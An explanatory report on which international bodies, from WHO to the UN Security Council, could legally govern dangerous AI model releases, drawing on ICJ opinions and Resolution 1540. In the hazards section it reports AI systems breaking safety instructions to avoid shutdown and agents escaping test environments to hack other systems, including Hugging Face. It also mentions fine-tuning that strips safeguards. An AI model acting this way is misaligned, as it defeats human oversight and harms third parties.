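# Which international bodies have legal authority over dangerous AI model releases

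## What a dangerous model release is and what kinds of international body exist

An AI model is a computer program that turns an input into text, code, images or actions using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training. A model release makes the model available to people outside the company that built it. Most releases raise no international security concerns, but some do because the model could help a user make a pathogen or break into a network, or could act in ways its developer cannot stop, and the people harmed may live far from the developer's country. Governments have created dozens of international bodies to deal with disease, weapons, telecommunications, trade and technical standards, and several may seem to have authority over such a release.

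An international body has a mandate only where its founding text or a later binding decision gives it authority to act on a subject, so a body can be relevant to a model release without having legal authority over it. Whether a mandate covers a particular release depends on the mandate's subject matter, the power it confers, whom it addresses, which states have joined, and when it applies. Much of this depends on how the model becomes available to others.

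### Forms of release

Model releases vary more than the words "open" and "closed" suggest. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to advanced systems, draws on researcher Irene Solaiman's description of release as a gradient. The gradient runs from fully closed models through staged release, hosted access and downloadable weights to full openness, and developers give up more control as they move along it.

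When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. The training data and code usually stay private, so specialists call these models "open-weight" rather than "open source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), a joint work of the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, calls such releases one-directional because a company can open a closed model later, but nobody can close an open one. A hosting site can take the file down, but people keep the copies they have already saved.

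When a developer offers a model as a service, the weights stay on servers it controls, and users reach the model through an app or an application programming interface (API), a channel for requests from other software. The developer can watch how people use the model and can quickly cut them off. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on June 12, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), explains that the company could not reliably sort its users by nationality. Within hours, it had switched off both models for everyone. The department ended the directive on June 30, according to Digital Policy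 Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. If Anthropic had published the weights, the letter would still have bound the company, but it would not have stopped the copies people had already downloaded.

Limited access means offering a model as a service only to users chosen by the developer or a government. Anthropic had tightly limited access to Mythos, the more capable of the two models, because of cybersecurity fears, the Associated Press (2026) reported. The Commerce Department authorised release to specific trusted partners, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown. *The UN Is Looking at AI From the Wrong Side*, an opinion essay in PassBlue, puts their number at roughly a hundred American institutions.

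One model can also move through these forms in turn. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first gave its GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners, then opened wider access and an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. An authority that could have halted the model during the early stages could have done little once the weights were published.

Internal deployment, a developer's own use or testing of a model it has not released, falls outside all of this. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public, and that a developer may never release a model at all. Staff can use such a model for legal or personnel tasks, or to build its successor.

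### Why the form matters in law

Laws usually start to apply at an event, such as a sale, a shipment or a first offer to customers. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, applies to providers "placing on the market" a model, which means making it available on the Union market for the first time. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how existing laws treat unreleased systems, found that some of these laws use a separate phrase, "putting into service", for internal use. But Pistillo considers it an open question whether the AI Act covers internal deployment, because the Act has exceptions for scientific research and for testing before a product reaches the market.

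Deciding when a model has been exported is also difficult. According to Rozenshtein, export-control law fits weights best because the weights are the technology itself. When a foreign customer uses a model through an API, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and it is far from clear that American law counts such use as an export. China's government made the distinction explicit in October 2026, when it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through APIs, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The rule could therefore cover a model that a company installs in a foreign data centre but not the same model offered to foreign users from servers at home.

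A model that never leaves the company may never reach a market or cross a border. Under the American "deemed-export" rule, which Rozenshtein describes, however, sharing restricted technology with a foreign colleague on American soil counts as exporting it to that colleague's own country. The June order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

A service can still be dangerous even if somebody can turn it off, because an off switch helps only after somebody has noticed a problem. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) rates a developer's ability to limit misuse of a proprietary model as "maximum but currently insufficient", compared with "almost none" for open weights.

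### Four hazards

**Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons.** A model can supply the practical troubleshooting that a would-be weapon maker once had to get from an experienced specialist. Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting related to biological risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. These scores don't show that someone could build a weapon with a model's help. They can also be read in opposite ways, either as evidence that one more open model added little to what people could already download, or as evidence that several irreversible releases had together brought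 open models close to the frontier before any public authority had ruled on any of them.

**Hacking.** Mythos is the obvious example, since its developer restricted it because of this risk. People still dispute how dangerous Fable, its more limited sibling, was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied that the method had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. The White House decided on both the suspension and the selective release, according to PassBlue, and no international body helped assess the evidence.

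**Loss of control** occurs when an AI system acts outside human oversight in ways its developers cannot readily stop. The United Nations panel points to laboratory tests in which systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have disclosed that agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Loss of control can happen without a release. Tse and colleagues left it off their list of open-weight risks because they saw no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse than a proprietary release does, but they say they will add it if such evidence appears.

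**Model weights can spread to people whom no safeguard binds.** *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that users have fine-tuned, or further trained, thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Disabling them can be difficult, but once one capable team has done it, that team can post the altered model for ordinary users to download and run. The largest models have some protection for now because running them takes expensive hardware and expertise. Most of the harm from the spread of weights comes from more people being able to use a model for weapons or hacking, and theft of a closed model's weights would have much the same effect.

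### Treaties, decisions and recommendations

An international body's power over any of these hazards depends on what states have agreed to. States agree mainly through treaties, which are written agreements binding under international law on the states that accept them. Signing a treaty usually shows that a state intends to join it. The state formally consents to be bound later, when it ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present must approve. A state that has signed but not ratified does not have to meet the treaty's obligations, although it should not act to defeat the treaty's purpose. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out these rules, also provides that a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without that state's consent.

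A treaty may set up a body and allow it to make decisions. A binding decision is one that its addressees are legally obliged to follow, because the states concerned accepted the body's power in advance. A recommendation by itself creates no such duty, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law. Recommendations can still matter a great deal, because regulators copy them into national rules and companies write them into contracts. *International AI Institutions*, a review of proposals for governing AI, observes that informal norms can carry force and win adoption even though they are harder to enforce than law.

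Most treaties place obligations on governments rather than companies. If a treaty required safety tests before an AI model's release, each member state would have to pass its own law to make companies run them, and a company would answer to its national regulator.

### Kinds of body

The United Nations Charter establishes six principal organs. All 193 member states have a vote in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on how states should act are normally recommendations. The Assembly can also create new bodies, and in 2025 it set up the scientific panel on AI to assess evidence without prescribing policy. The Security Council, which has fifteen members, can make decisions that bind states.

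Specialized agencies, such as the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), are organisations with their own treaties, members and budgets, linked to the UN by agreements under Articles 57 and 63 of the Charter. Their powers come from their own founding texts and vary widely. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024), which drew on more than 40 UN entities, presents the system's role in AI chiefly as convening governments and experts, setting norms and building capacity. These functions give the system influence but not the power to stop a product.

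Some organisations, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, work with the UN under other kinds of agreement. Both can send inspectors into facilities, which few international bodies can do, and each does so for a particular class of material.

A treaty can also exist with hardly any organisation behind it. The Biological Weapons Convention is binding and bans an entire category of weapon, but it has no inspectorate to check laboratories. It has only periodic meetings of its members and a small Implementation Support Unit.

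Export-control arrangements are even looser. Governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use technology, agree on lists of sensitive items, and each controls those items under its own law. The June 2026 order to Anthropic most likely rested on a national statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

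The World Trade Organization's treaties limit the restrictions that governments may put on trade, and the organization does not license products. Its rules therefore affect a government that blocks a foreign model more than the developer that released it.

Standards organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publish technical specifications. ISO's members are national standards bodies, and companies can choose whether to follow its standards unless a law or contract requires them to. The categories overlap a little because the ITU also writes standards.

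The European Union differs from all of these bodies because its 27 member states have given it power to make regulations that apply directly to companies, without national laws to implement them. The AI Act is one such regulation. The EU can therefore place duties on an American or Chinese developer that offers a model on the EU market, even though neither country is a member.

### Where the developers are

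That reach through the market matters because so few states host the companies involved. According to figures cited by the United Nations panel, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13. The United States also held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China 15%. Private firms produced 91% of the notable models, so most decisions about safeguards and access are made by companies that no treaty addresses directly. A treaty ratified by every state except the United States and China would not have obliged the home governments of 94 of that year's 107 notable models to control their release.

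## Five questions that show whether a body has legal authority over a release

Anyone can check whether an international body has authority over a dangerous release by reading the body's founding text. Five questions tell the reader what to look for:

1. Does the text cover the subject, meaning the hazard or activity at issue?
2. What may the body do about it: study, recommend, set rules, inspect, prohibit or punish?
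3. Whom do its decisions bind, states or companies?
4. Has the developer's home state joined?
5. Can the body act before a release, only after it, or only after harm?

A body can stop a release only if all five questions have favourable answers. A body that cannot prohibit a release may still give advice that governments follow, so it helps to note which questions it fails.

The founding text of an international body is a treaty, and judges interpret it as one. The International Court of Justice's *Legality of the Use by a State of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) sets out the method. It is an advisory opinion, a non-binding answer from the UN's principal court to a legal question from a UN body. Judges start with the ordinary meaning of the text's words, in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They also consider later practice if it shows that the members agree on what the text means.

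### Subject and power

The subject usually appears in the opening articles, under headings such as "objective", "purposes" or "functions". The objective alone is a poor guide because drafters make it broad. Article 1 of the World Health Organization (WHO) Constitution sets the goal of the highest possible level of health for all peoples. Wars, famines and dangerous roads all lower that level, but WHO governs none of them. Article 2 is more useful because it lists 22 functions, which a reader can check for one that covers the activity at issue.

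The most common mistake is to treat an agency's AI programme as evidence of legal authority. An agency may publish guidance on diagnostic software, train officials or host a conference on AI without having any authority over which models companies release. Contributing to the UN system's white paper on AI governance does not give an agency a mandate over AI either. A reader can check by finding the article that authorises the agency's AI work and seeing what else, if anything, it allows.

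The verbs in a body's founding document show what powers it has. WHO's functions include studying, reporting, assisting and informing, and Article 2(k) lets it propose conventions and make recommendations on international health. Neither proposals nor recommendations bind anyone by themselves. Stronger verbs such as "decide" or "require" matter only if another article obliges members to comply. A right to inspect does not include a right to prohibit, and a body that can prohibit something may still be unable to punish anyone for doing it.

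A body can also have binding powers on one matter and none on another. The UN General Assembly can require each member to pay a share of the UN's expenses, but it cannot give orders to an aggressor. The International Court of Justice explained in *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962) that only the Security Council can require coercive action.

Reports and summit declarations can lack legal force even when they look like exercises of power. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the usual template for proposed scientific panels on AI, aims to be "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive", according to *International AI Institutions*. If a similar panel found that an AI model could help someone start a pandemic, nobody would have to withdraw the model. The same review classes the G7 and G20, where the leaders of large economies meet, as informal organisations.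 They have no founding treaty to give them legal powers, so their declarations record political agreements.

### Addressee, membership and timing

The addressee is whoever has to obey, and most founding texts name "Members" or "States Parties" rather than companies. A developer that signs voluntary safety commitments at a summit may seem legally bound by them, but the organisers gain no legal power to enforce them.

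Membership is the only one of the five questions that readers cannot answer from the founding text alone. The text explains how states join and leave, but readers also need the current list of parties, which is kept by the treaty's depositary (the office that keeps its records). A state that has sent a minister to a summit, taken an observer's seat or signed without ratifying may look like a member without being one. The version of the text matters too. WHO's Constitution opened for signature in 1946, took effect in 1948 and had gone through five sets of amendments by 1994.

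When a body can act depends on the event that triggers its power. WHO may give aid in an emergency when a government requests or accepts it, so this power depends on consent and begins after something has gone wrong, which is usually too late for open weights.

A body's aim of preventing harm does not by itself give it the power to act early. In the 1990s WHO's members argued that doctors could do so little after a nuclear attack that prevention was the only remedy. The International Court of Justice accepted that WHO could take preventive action, but only within the functions listed in its Constitution.

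### The health agency that asked about nuclear weapons

In 1993, Vanuatu, Ecuador, Panama and Mexico wanted WHO's assembly to ask the International Court of Justice whether, given the health and environmental effects, a state that used nuclear weapons in war would breach its obligations under international law, including the WHO Constitution.

The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Weeramantry* (1996) recounts the debate. The United States objected that the resolution would draw WHO into arms-control debates that belonged to other UN bodies. WHO's own legal counsel advised that the health effects of nuclear weapons fell "squarely within the mandate", but that the lawfulness of using them normally fell outside it. In a secret ballot, the delegates voted 73 to 40 to send the question anyway.

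On July 8, 1996, the Court voted eleven to three not to answer WHO's question. A specialized agency may request an opinion only if it is authorised to do so, the question is legal, and the question arises within the scope of the agency's activities. A 1948 agreement with the UN authorised WHO to request opinions, and the judges considered the question legal even though it was also political. But the Court found that the question did not arise within the scope of WHO's activities.

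The Court distinguished the effects of nuclear weapons from their legality. WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons "or of any other hazardous activity" and take preventive measures to protect people. But none of its 22 functions mentioned the legality of hazardous activities or depended on it. An attack would do the same damage to health whether or not it was lawful, so WHO's work to prevent or treat that damage would be the same.

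This distinction rests on the rule that an international organisation has only the powers that states give it to promote the common interests they have entrusted to it, whereas states have general competence. The Court calls this the "principle of speciality", and lawyers also speak of attributed powers. The judges saw the whole UN system as built on this principle, with the UN holding general powers and each agency working in its own sector. The use of force, the regulation of armaments and disarmament belong to the UN itself. The judges reasoned that the word "specialized" would mean almost nothing if an agency could rule on the legality of any weapon that affected its objectives.

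WHO's supporters tried to get around the limit by arguing that the resolution was valid because the required majority had passed it. The Court replied that a resolution can be passed by the correct procedure and still exceed an organisation's powers. The General Assembly had welcomed WHO's request, but the judges took this as political support, not as a ruling on WHO's competence. Years of WHO reports on nuclear war did not strengthen the case, because they dealt with health and not with law.

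On the same day, the Court did answer a broader question about nuclear weapons from the General Assembly, so the problem was which body had asked, not the subject.

### Judging a model that helps make pathogens

Suppose a developer plans to publish the weights of a model that would give real help in making a pathogen, and governments ask a health agency with a charter like WHO's to judge the release. Under the Court's reading, the agency could study the health part of that request, including how much more likely the model makes an outbreak, how bad one could be, and how hospitals should prepare. It could probably also recommend that governments require safeguards.

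Under the Court's reasoning, whether the developer may lawfully publish the weights falls outside the agency's functions, because patients would need the same vaccines and care either way. The agency's charter would therefore give it no basis for declaring the release unlawful, let alone ordering the developer to stop it.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is inexact because the Court relied partly on the UN's responsibility for force and disarmament, and a company that publishes software is not using force. The UN Charter does not assign AI models to any organ, so a health agency would be intruding less on another body's work. This helps the agency only a little, because it still needs a function of its own that covers the release. The agency could also weaken its case by describing the model as a tool for making weapons, since that brings the matter closer to arms regulation, which the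 Court placed outside the agencies' authority.

### Powers that a charter implies

The Court has long accepted that an organisation can hold powers its charter does not mention. In 1948, after a series of what it called "tragic events" involving UN agents, the General Assembly asked the Court whether the UN could claim compensation from a state responsible for injuring one of them. The UN Charter did not address the question.

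In *Reparation for Injuries Suffered in the Service of the United Nations* (1949), the International Court of Justice inferred one of the UN's powers from its duties. The UN sends people on dangerous missions, and the Court reasoned that they cannot work independently if they must rely on their own governments for protection. The UN therefore has to protect them itself, which requires the power to demand reparation from the state at fault. The Court held that the UN had this power "by necessary implication" because it was essential to the UN's duties. *Dissenting Opinion by Judge Hackworth* (1949) rejected an implied power to bring claims on behalf of the victims, but readily accepted one to recover the UN's own losses.

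Necessity is a demanding test for stretching a charter to cover AI. A health agency could plausibly say that, to prepare for engineered outbreaks, it needs to hire people who understand AI models or make agreements with developers to see their test results. It would have a much harder time showing that it needs the power to halt a release, since health agencies have tracked and fought outbreaks for decades without it. An order to a developer would also differ from what the Court allowed in 1949, when it let the UN enforce obligations that states already owed it. The order would create a new obligation for a company that had never agreed to the charter.

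The International Court of Justice took a broader view of the UN's powers in its 1962 opinion. It had to decide whether members must share the costs of UN forces in the Middle East and the Congo. Opponents argued that only the Security Council could take action on peace and security, so the General Assembly could not make members pay. The Court ruled against them by nine votes to five, according to its own summary. The judges said they would presume that a UN action was within the organization's powers if it appeared appropriate to one of the UN's stated purposes, which they called broad but not unlimited. The UN has no regular procedure for testing whether an act is valid, so each organ must judge its own jurisdiction, at least at first.

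This presumption would help the General Assembly if it set up an office to test how useful models are to weapon makers. International peace is one of the UN's purposes, so anyone who challenged the office would have to overcome the presumption. But the presumption concerns what the UN may do and does not oblige outsiders to cooperate. The UN force of 1956 entered Egypt with the government's consent, and the Court relied on that consent when it found that the force was not an enforcement action, which only the Security Council could have authorised. By analogy, the office could test a model if the developer and its government agreed, but it could not demand the weights from either.

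### Mandates that grow through practice

Peacekeeping is also an example of a mandate that grew through use, since the Charter has no article on it. The Assembly created the 1956 force without a dissenting vote and kept financing it, and by 1962 the judges could cite a record of practice. The court had already accepted in its 1949 opinion that an organisation's rights and duties depend partly on functions "developed in practice".

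Practice matters for AI because states often prefer to adapt existing institutions rather than found new ones. *International AI Institutions* describes strong trends towards doing this and towards extending existing norms. One proposal is for treaty bodies to adopt resolutions clarifying how an existing treaty covers AI systems. This avoids formally amending a charter, but it depends on what members will accept.

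WHO's defeat suggests that an agency's practice must concern the disputed power itself and show that its members agree. WHO's reports on nuclear war did not concern the disputed power, and the 1993 resolution did not show agreement because it was the first of its kind and 40 members had voted against it. Similarly, twenty years of guidance on medical AI would support an agency's power to issue more guidance, but not a power to vet models before release. For that, the agency would need a record of vetting them, accepted by the states where the developers are based.

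Those states are also the most likely to object. By Weeramantry's count, only nine of WHO's 189 members contested its competence before the Court, but four of the nine had nuclear weapons. If the United States or China objected the first time an agency tried to vet a model, that would probably keep any agreed practice from forming. Asking the Court to settle the matter would also be much slower than publishing a model, which a developer can do in an afternoon. More than three years passed between WHO's vote and the Court's refusal.

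### The case for a wider reading

The three dissenters of 1996 offer the best arguments for reading a charter more broadly. Koroma, in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Koroma* (1996), accepted that organisations have limited powers but thought the majority had changed WHO's question from one about states' obligations, in view of the effects on health, to one about the legality of the weapons. He also argued that WHO had an implied power to seek legal guidance it needed for its work. Judge Shahabuddeen (1996) argued that the Court should have answered the question, because whether the WHO Constitution forbids members to cause such health effects in war was part of the merits.

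Weeramantry disputed the majority's distinction between an act's effects and its legality. He argued that an agency planning for a disaster needs to know whether the act that would cause it is legal, because a legal act gives the agency more to prepare for. The argument may be stronger for AI models than it was for bombs. If companies may lawfully publish a dangerous model, more of them are likely to do so, and health planners should expect more attempts at misuse. The law can therefore affect how often injuries happen, which the majority did not address when it answered that the injuries would be the same.

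Weeramantry also denied that one body's authority over a subject excludes other bodies. WHO shares an interest in herbicides with the Food and Agriculture Organization, and in nuclear waste with the International Atomic Energy Agency. He imagined that, before any treaty banned biological weapons, a country had rockets carrying a virus such as Ebola. He thought that if WHO had asked whether using them was lawful, nobody would have taken seriously the objection that this was a matter of peace and security. WHO had called for a rapid ban on chemical and biological weapons in 1970, and he found no sign that any member had accused it of exceeding its mandate.

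But even Weeramantry claimed only that WHO could put the question to the Court, and he conceded that laying down rules on the use of nuclear weapons "would be beyond its competence". On his reading, a health agency could ask the Court whether states may allow the release of a model that helps make pathogens. It could also warn the public and press governments for a ban, but it could not order the developer to keep the weights private.

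## The UN Security Council's power to bind every state

The UN Security Council can order governments to ban a dangerous release, while a health agency can only press them to. The Council has five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) and ten members that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. The UN Charter does not mention AI, so the Council's authority over a model would have to come from four general articles.

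### From a threat to an order

Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. The Charter does not define these terms. Since a threat is enough, the Council can act before anyone has been hurt.

Article 41 then lets the Council choose measures that do not involve armed force, such as cutting off trade, transport and communications. In 1993 the Council set up a criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The first man it tried, Duško Tadić, objected that the Charter gave the Council no power to create courts. The tribunal's appeal judges rejected his objection in 1995 because Article 41 does not limit the Council to the measures it lists. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Council also required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and to admit inspectors from a UN commission. On paper, the Council could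 therefore order every state to stop websites from hosting a particular model's weights, or order one state to open a developer's laboratory to inspection.

UN members agree in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out the Council's decisions, but not every sentence in a resolution is a decision. The International Court of Justice advised in 1971 that a resolution's binding force depends on its wording, the discussions that led to it and the Charter articles it invokes. "Decides that all States shall" normally creates a duty, while "calls upon" and "urges" usually do not.

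Article 103 gives duties under the Charter priority over duties under other treaties. In 1992, the Council ordered Libya to surrender two men suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. Libya argued that a treaty on aviation sabotage allowed it to try them at home. The Court declined to protect Libya while the case was pending, because the duty to obey the Council appeared to prevail over the treaty. By the same logic, a government that the Council ordered to block a foreign model could not use a trade agreement as a reason to refuse.

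These articles bind every UN member, including the United States and China. The Council could also act on a model still in internal deployment, because it does not have to wait for a sale, an export or a market launch.

### How the idea of a threat widened

The Charter's drafters were thinking mainly of armies crossing borders. In January 1992 the Council's members declared that the spread of weapons of mass destruction was itself a threat to peace, and that instability could also have economic, social, humanitarian and ecological sources. Later that year the Council found that the human suffering caused by Somalia's civil war was a threat to peace.

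In Resolution 2177, adopted in September 2014, the Security Council went further and determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security, although the outbreak was natural, no army had attacked and no government was to blame. The Council could surely reach the same conclusion about an outbreak that someone caused with an AI model's help.

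A model that has not yet harmed anyone is a harder case, but the Council has acted on risk alone before. In the preamble to Resolution 1540 (2004), it was "gravely concerned" that terrorists and other private actors might acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, without citing any particular attack. France made a similar case for AI in September 2026, arguing that it makes dual-use expertise (knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses) easier to obtain in the cyber, biological and chemical fields, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That would bring AI within the Council's remit. However, the centre's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) lists the meaning of Article 39 for AI among the questions that remain "underdeveloped".

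The Security Council's finding that a threat exists does not by itself impose a legal obligation on anyone. Resolution 2177 did not invoke Chapter VII, the part of the Charter that contains Articles 39 and 41, and only called on states to lift their general travel restrictions. The following month, Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to most people from the countries worst affected by Ebola. A resolution that described dangerous models as a threat and urged governments to supervise them would likewise impose no legal obligation on developers.

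### Rules for every state

Before 2001, the Council mostly used its binding powers to address particular conflicts or governments. Resolution 1373, adopted seventeen days after the September 11 attacks, required every state to criminalize the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. It named no country and had no end date. It also requires states to cut off the supply of weapons to terrorists, but a general-purpose model is not a weapon in the ordinary sense, and a developer that posts one online is not supplying it to terrorists in particular.

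Resolution 1540 comes closer to AI. It began with a speech by President George W. Bush in September 2003, and the United States then negotiated a draft among the permanent members, according to SIPRI's *Appendix 11A*, a study by the Stockholm peace research institute. The Council adopted it unanimously on April 28, 2004. The resolution requires every state to do three things:

- refrain from supporting non-state actors that try to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
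- pass and enforce laws that forbid any non-state actor to make, acquire or use such weapons, or to help or finance anyone who does;
- set up domestic controls to prevent the weapons from spreading, including security measures, border policing and export controls for "related materials".

A non-state actor is any person or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. This covers a terrorist cell, a student working alone and, for some purposes, an AI company. States must already prohibit such actors from building a biological weapon, including with a chatbot's help, and prohibit developers from knowingly helping them. But the resolution leaves national law to decide how much a helper must know, and few criminal courts would convict a company as an accomplice because a stranger misused its publicly released model. Whether states must control the release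 itself depends mostly on what counts as "related materials".

### Could weights be "related materials"?

Resolution 1540 defines related materials as "materials, equipment and technology" that could be used to design, develop, produce or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. A relevant multilateral treaty or arrangement must also cover them, or they must appear on a national control list.

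There is a good textual argument for including weights. They are technology in the ordinary sense of the word, and Rozenshtein takes the same view under American export law. The resolution counts a missile or drone as a means of delivery only if it was "specially designed" for that purpose, but it counts technology as a related material if it "could be used" for weapons. A developer therefore could not escape the definition by showing that most people use the model for harmless purposes. In Resolution 2325, adopted in 2016, the Council also encouraged states to control intangible transfers of technology, so its members evidently thought that 1540 covered more than machines and chemicals.

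The argument against starts with the other condition, that a treaty, arrangement or list must cover the item. This excludes textbooks and laptops, which could also help a weapon maker, and it excludes any model that no arrangement or list covers. Export-control arrangements usually define technology as the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, a definition that fits model weights poorly because they have many unrelated uses. The arrangements also generally exempt information in the public domain, so a developer might argue that weights become exempt as soon as it publishes them. The duties, such as accounting for items and policing borders, suit things that officials can count and secure. They could apply to weights on a company's servers, but would be hard to apply to copies on thousands of private computers.

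Model outputs are easier to fit under existing export controls. If a model writes detailed, unpublished instructions for producing a pathogen on an export-control list, those instructions are much closer to the specific information that the controls cover. A state might then have to stop the developer's service from sending them abroad, but it could do so with a filter or a licence condition and leave the model available.

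Resolution 1540 could already cover some model outputs, but weights probably have to be on a state's control list first. A state that lists them would have to describe the weights precisely, preferably by what the model can do in tests, such as how much it helps with making a listed pathogen. An entry based on size alone might catch harmless models and would not show any link to weapons. The state would also have to make clear that publishing the weights does not exempt them from control, and that posting them online counts as an export. To cover services too, it would have to treat foreign access through an API as an export. China's draft export controls of October 2026 might list some models, but Resolution 1540 would cover those models only if they could also be used for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

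The definition does not specify whose list counts. If any state's list were enough, one government could create duties for the other 192 by changing its own regulations, so it is more plausible that each state's duties depend on its own list. Under that reading, a company could publish a model from a country that had not listed it. The resolution only "calls upon" states to develop control lists where necessary, and it does not oblige them to add AI models.

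The resolution's committee could not close the gap either. It consists of all fifteen Council members and, with the help of a group of experts, reviews states' reports on their laws and matches states that need assistance with those that offer it. It does not investigate companies, prosecute anyone or impose sanctions. Chatham House's *Terrorism and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), a legal briefing written a few months after the vote, predicted that the resolution's effectiveness would depend largely on whether the committee and supportive states could get it carried out worldwide.

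### The Council's debates on AI

The United Kingdom convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). Members also held informal meetings on disinformation and on trustworthy AI. In September 2025, South Korea's president chaired a high-level open debate.

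The Council held its first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable models on September 23, 2026. Two months earlier, OpenAI's escaped agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). France invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face to speak, along with Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI. Bengio told the ambassadors that the dangers were "real and imminent" and called for licensing the most advanced models.

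The company heads also asked for international rules. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Resolution 1540 already requires states to outlaw private work on biological weapons, whatever tools are used, so a new ban would add more if it also placed duties on the tools' developers.

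Governments disagreed about what to do next. The French foreign minister urged states to write rules together within the UN. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Russia's deputy ambassador wanted each state to decide its own controls, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026, in Chinese). China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

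The formal results have been limited. On September 11, 2026, the Council issued a presidential statement, which all its members accept but which does not normally bind anyone. It was the Council's first on terrorism in five years and followed reportedly tense talks, partly over the wording on new technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), a UN News report. The statement expressed concern about terrorists' use of new technologies. Xinhua's account of the text, *UN Security Council voices concern over evolving nature of terrorist attacks* (2026), mentions the internet and drones but not AI.

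The Council set up an informal group of experts on technology, peace and security, which first met on November 18. Six days later, Secretary-General António Guterres asked the Council for common baselines for frontier AI and "credible and independent oversight", and said that the companies must be held accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He pointed to the General Assembly's new AI panel and dialogue as the places to build cooperation. By early December, the Council had made no binding decision on AI model releases.

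### The veto

The Council needs nine votes for any non-procedural decision, and a permanent member can block one by voting against it, but not by abstaining. A state involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when it takes measures under Chapter VII. The United States or China could therefore veto an order about a model from its own country. A complaint to the Council under the Biological Weapons Convention would face the same obstacle.

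The United States seems unlikely to support broad controls. President Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" in September 2026 (Roytburg, 2026). *Aware but Unwired* concludes that the permanent members disagree too much to create even a dedicated AI body or agenda item, and recommends using the Council's existing tools instead.

But no permanent member vetoed Resolution 1540, because all five wanted to keep these weapons away from private groups. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how the American initiative narrowed into a code of conduct that the five could accept. The United States and China have since reached a limited deal on AI incidents outside the Council, so a narrow resolution on terrorists' use of AI is conceivable. A resolution restricting what American and Chinese companies may publish would be much harder to pass.

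### Dependence on governments

Even a unanimous Council would need governments to carry out its orders. For instance, it can put companies and individuals on a sanctions list, but governments have to freeze their bank accounts. Courts can also block enforcement. In 2008 the European Court of Justice struck down the EU's freeze on the assets of Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman on the Council's list, because the EU had not respected his basic rights. The ruling did not cancel the Council's listing, but it showed that a developer might successfully challenge the local law enforcing a Council order.

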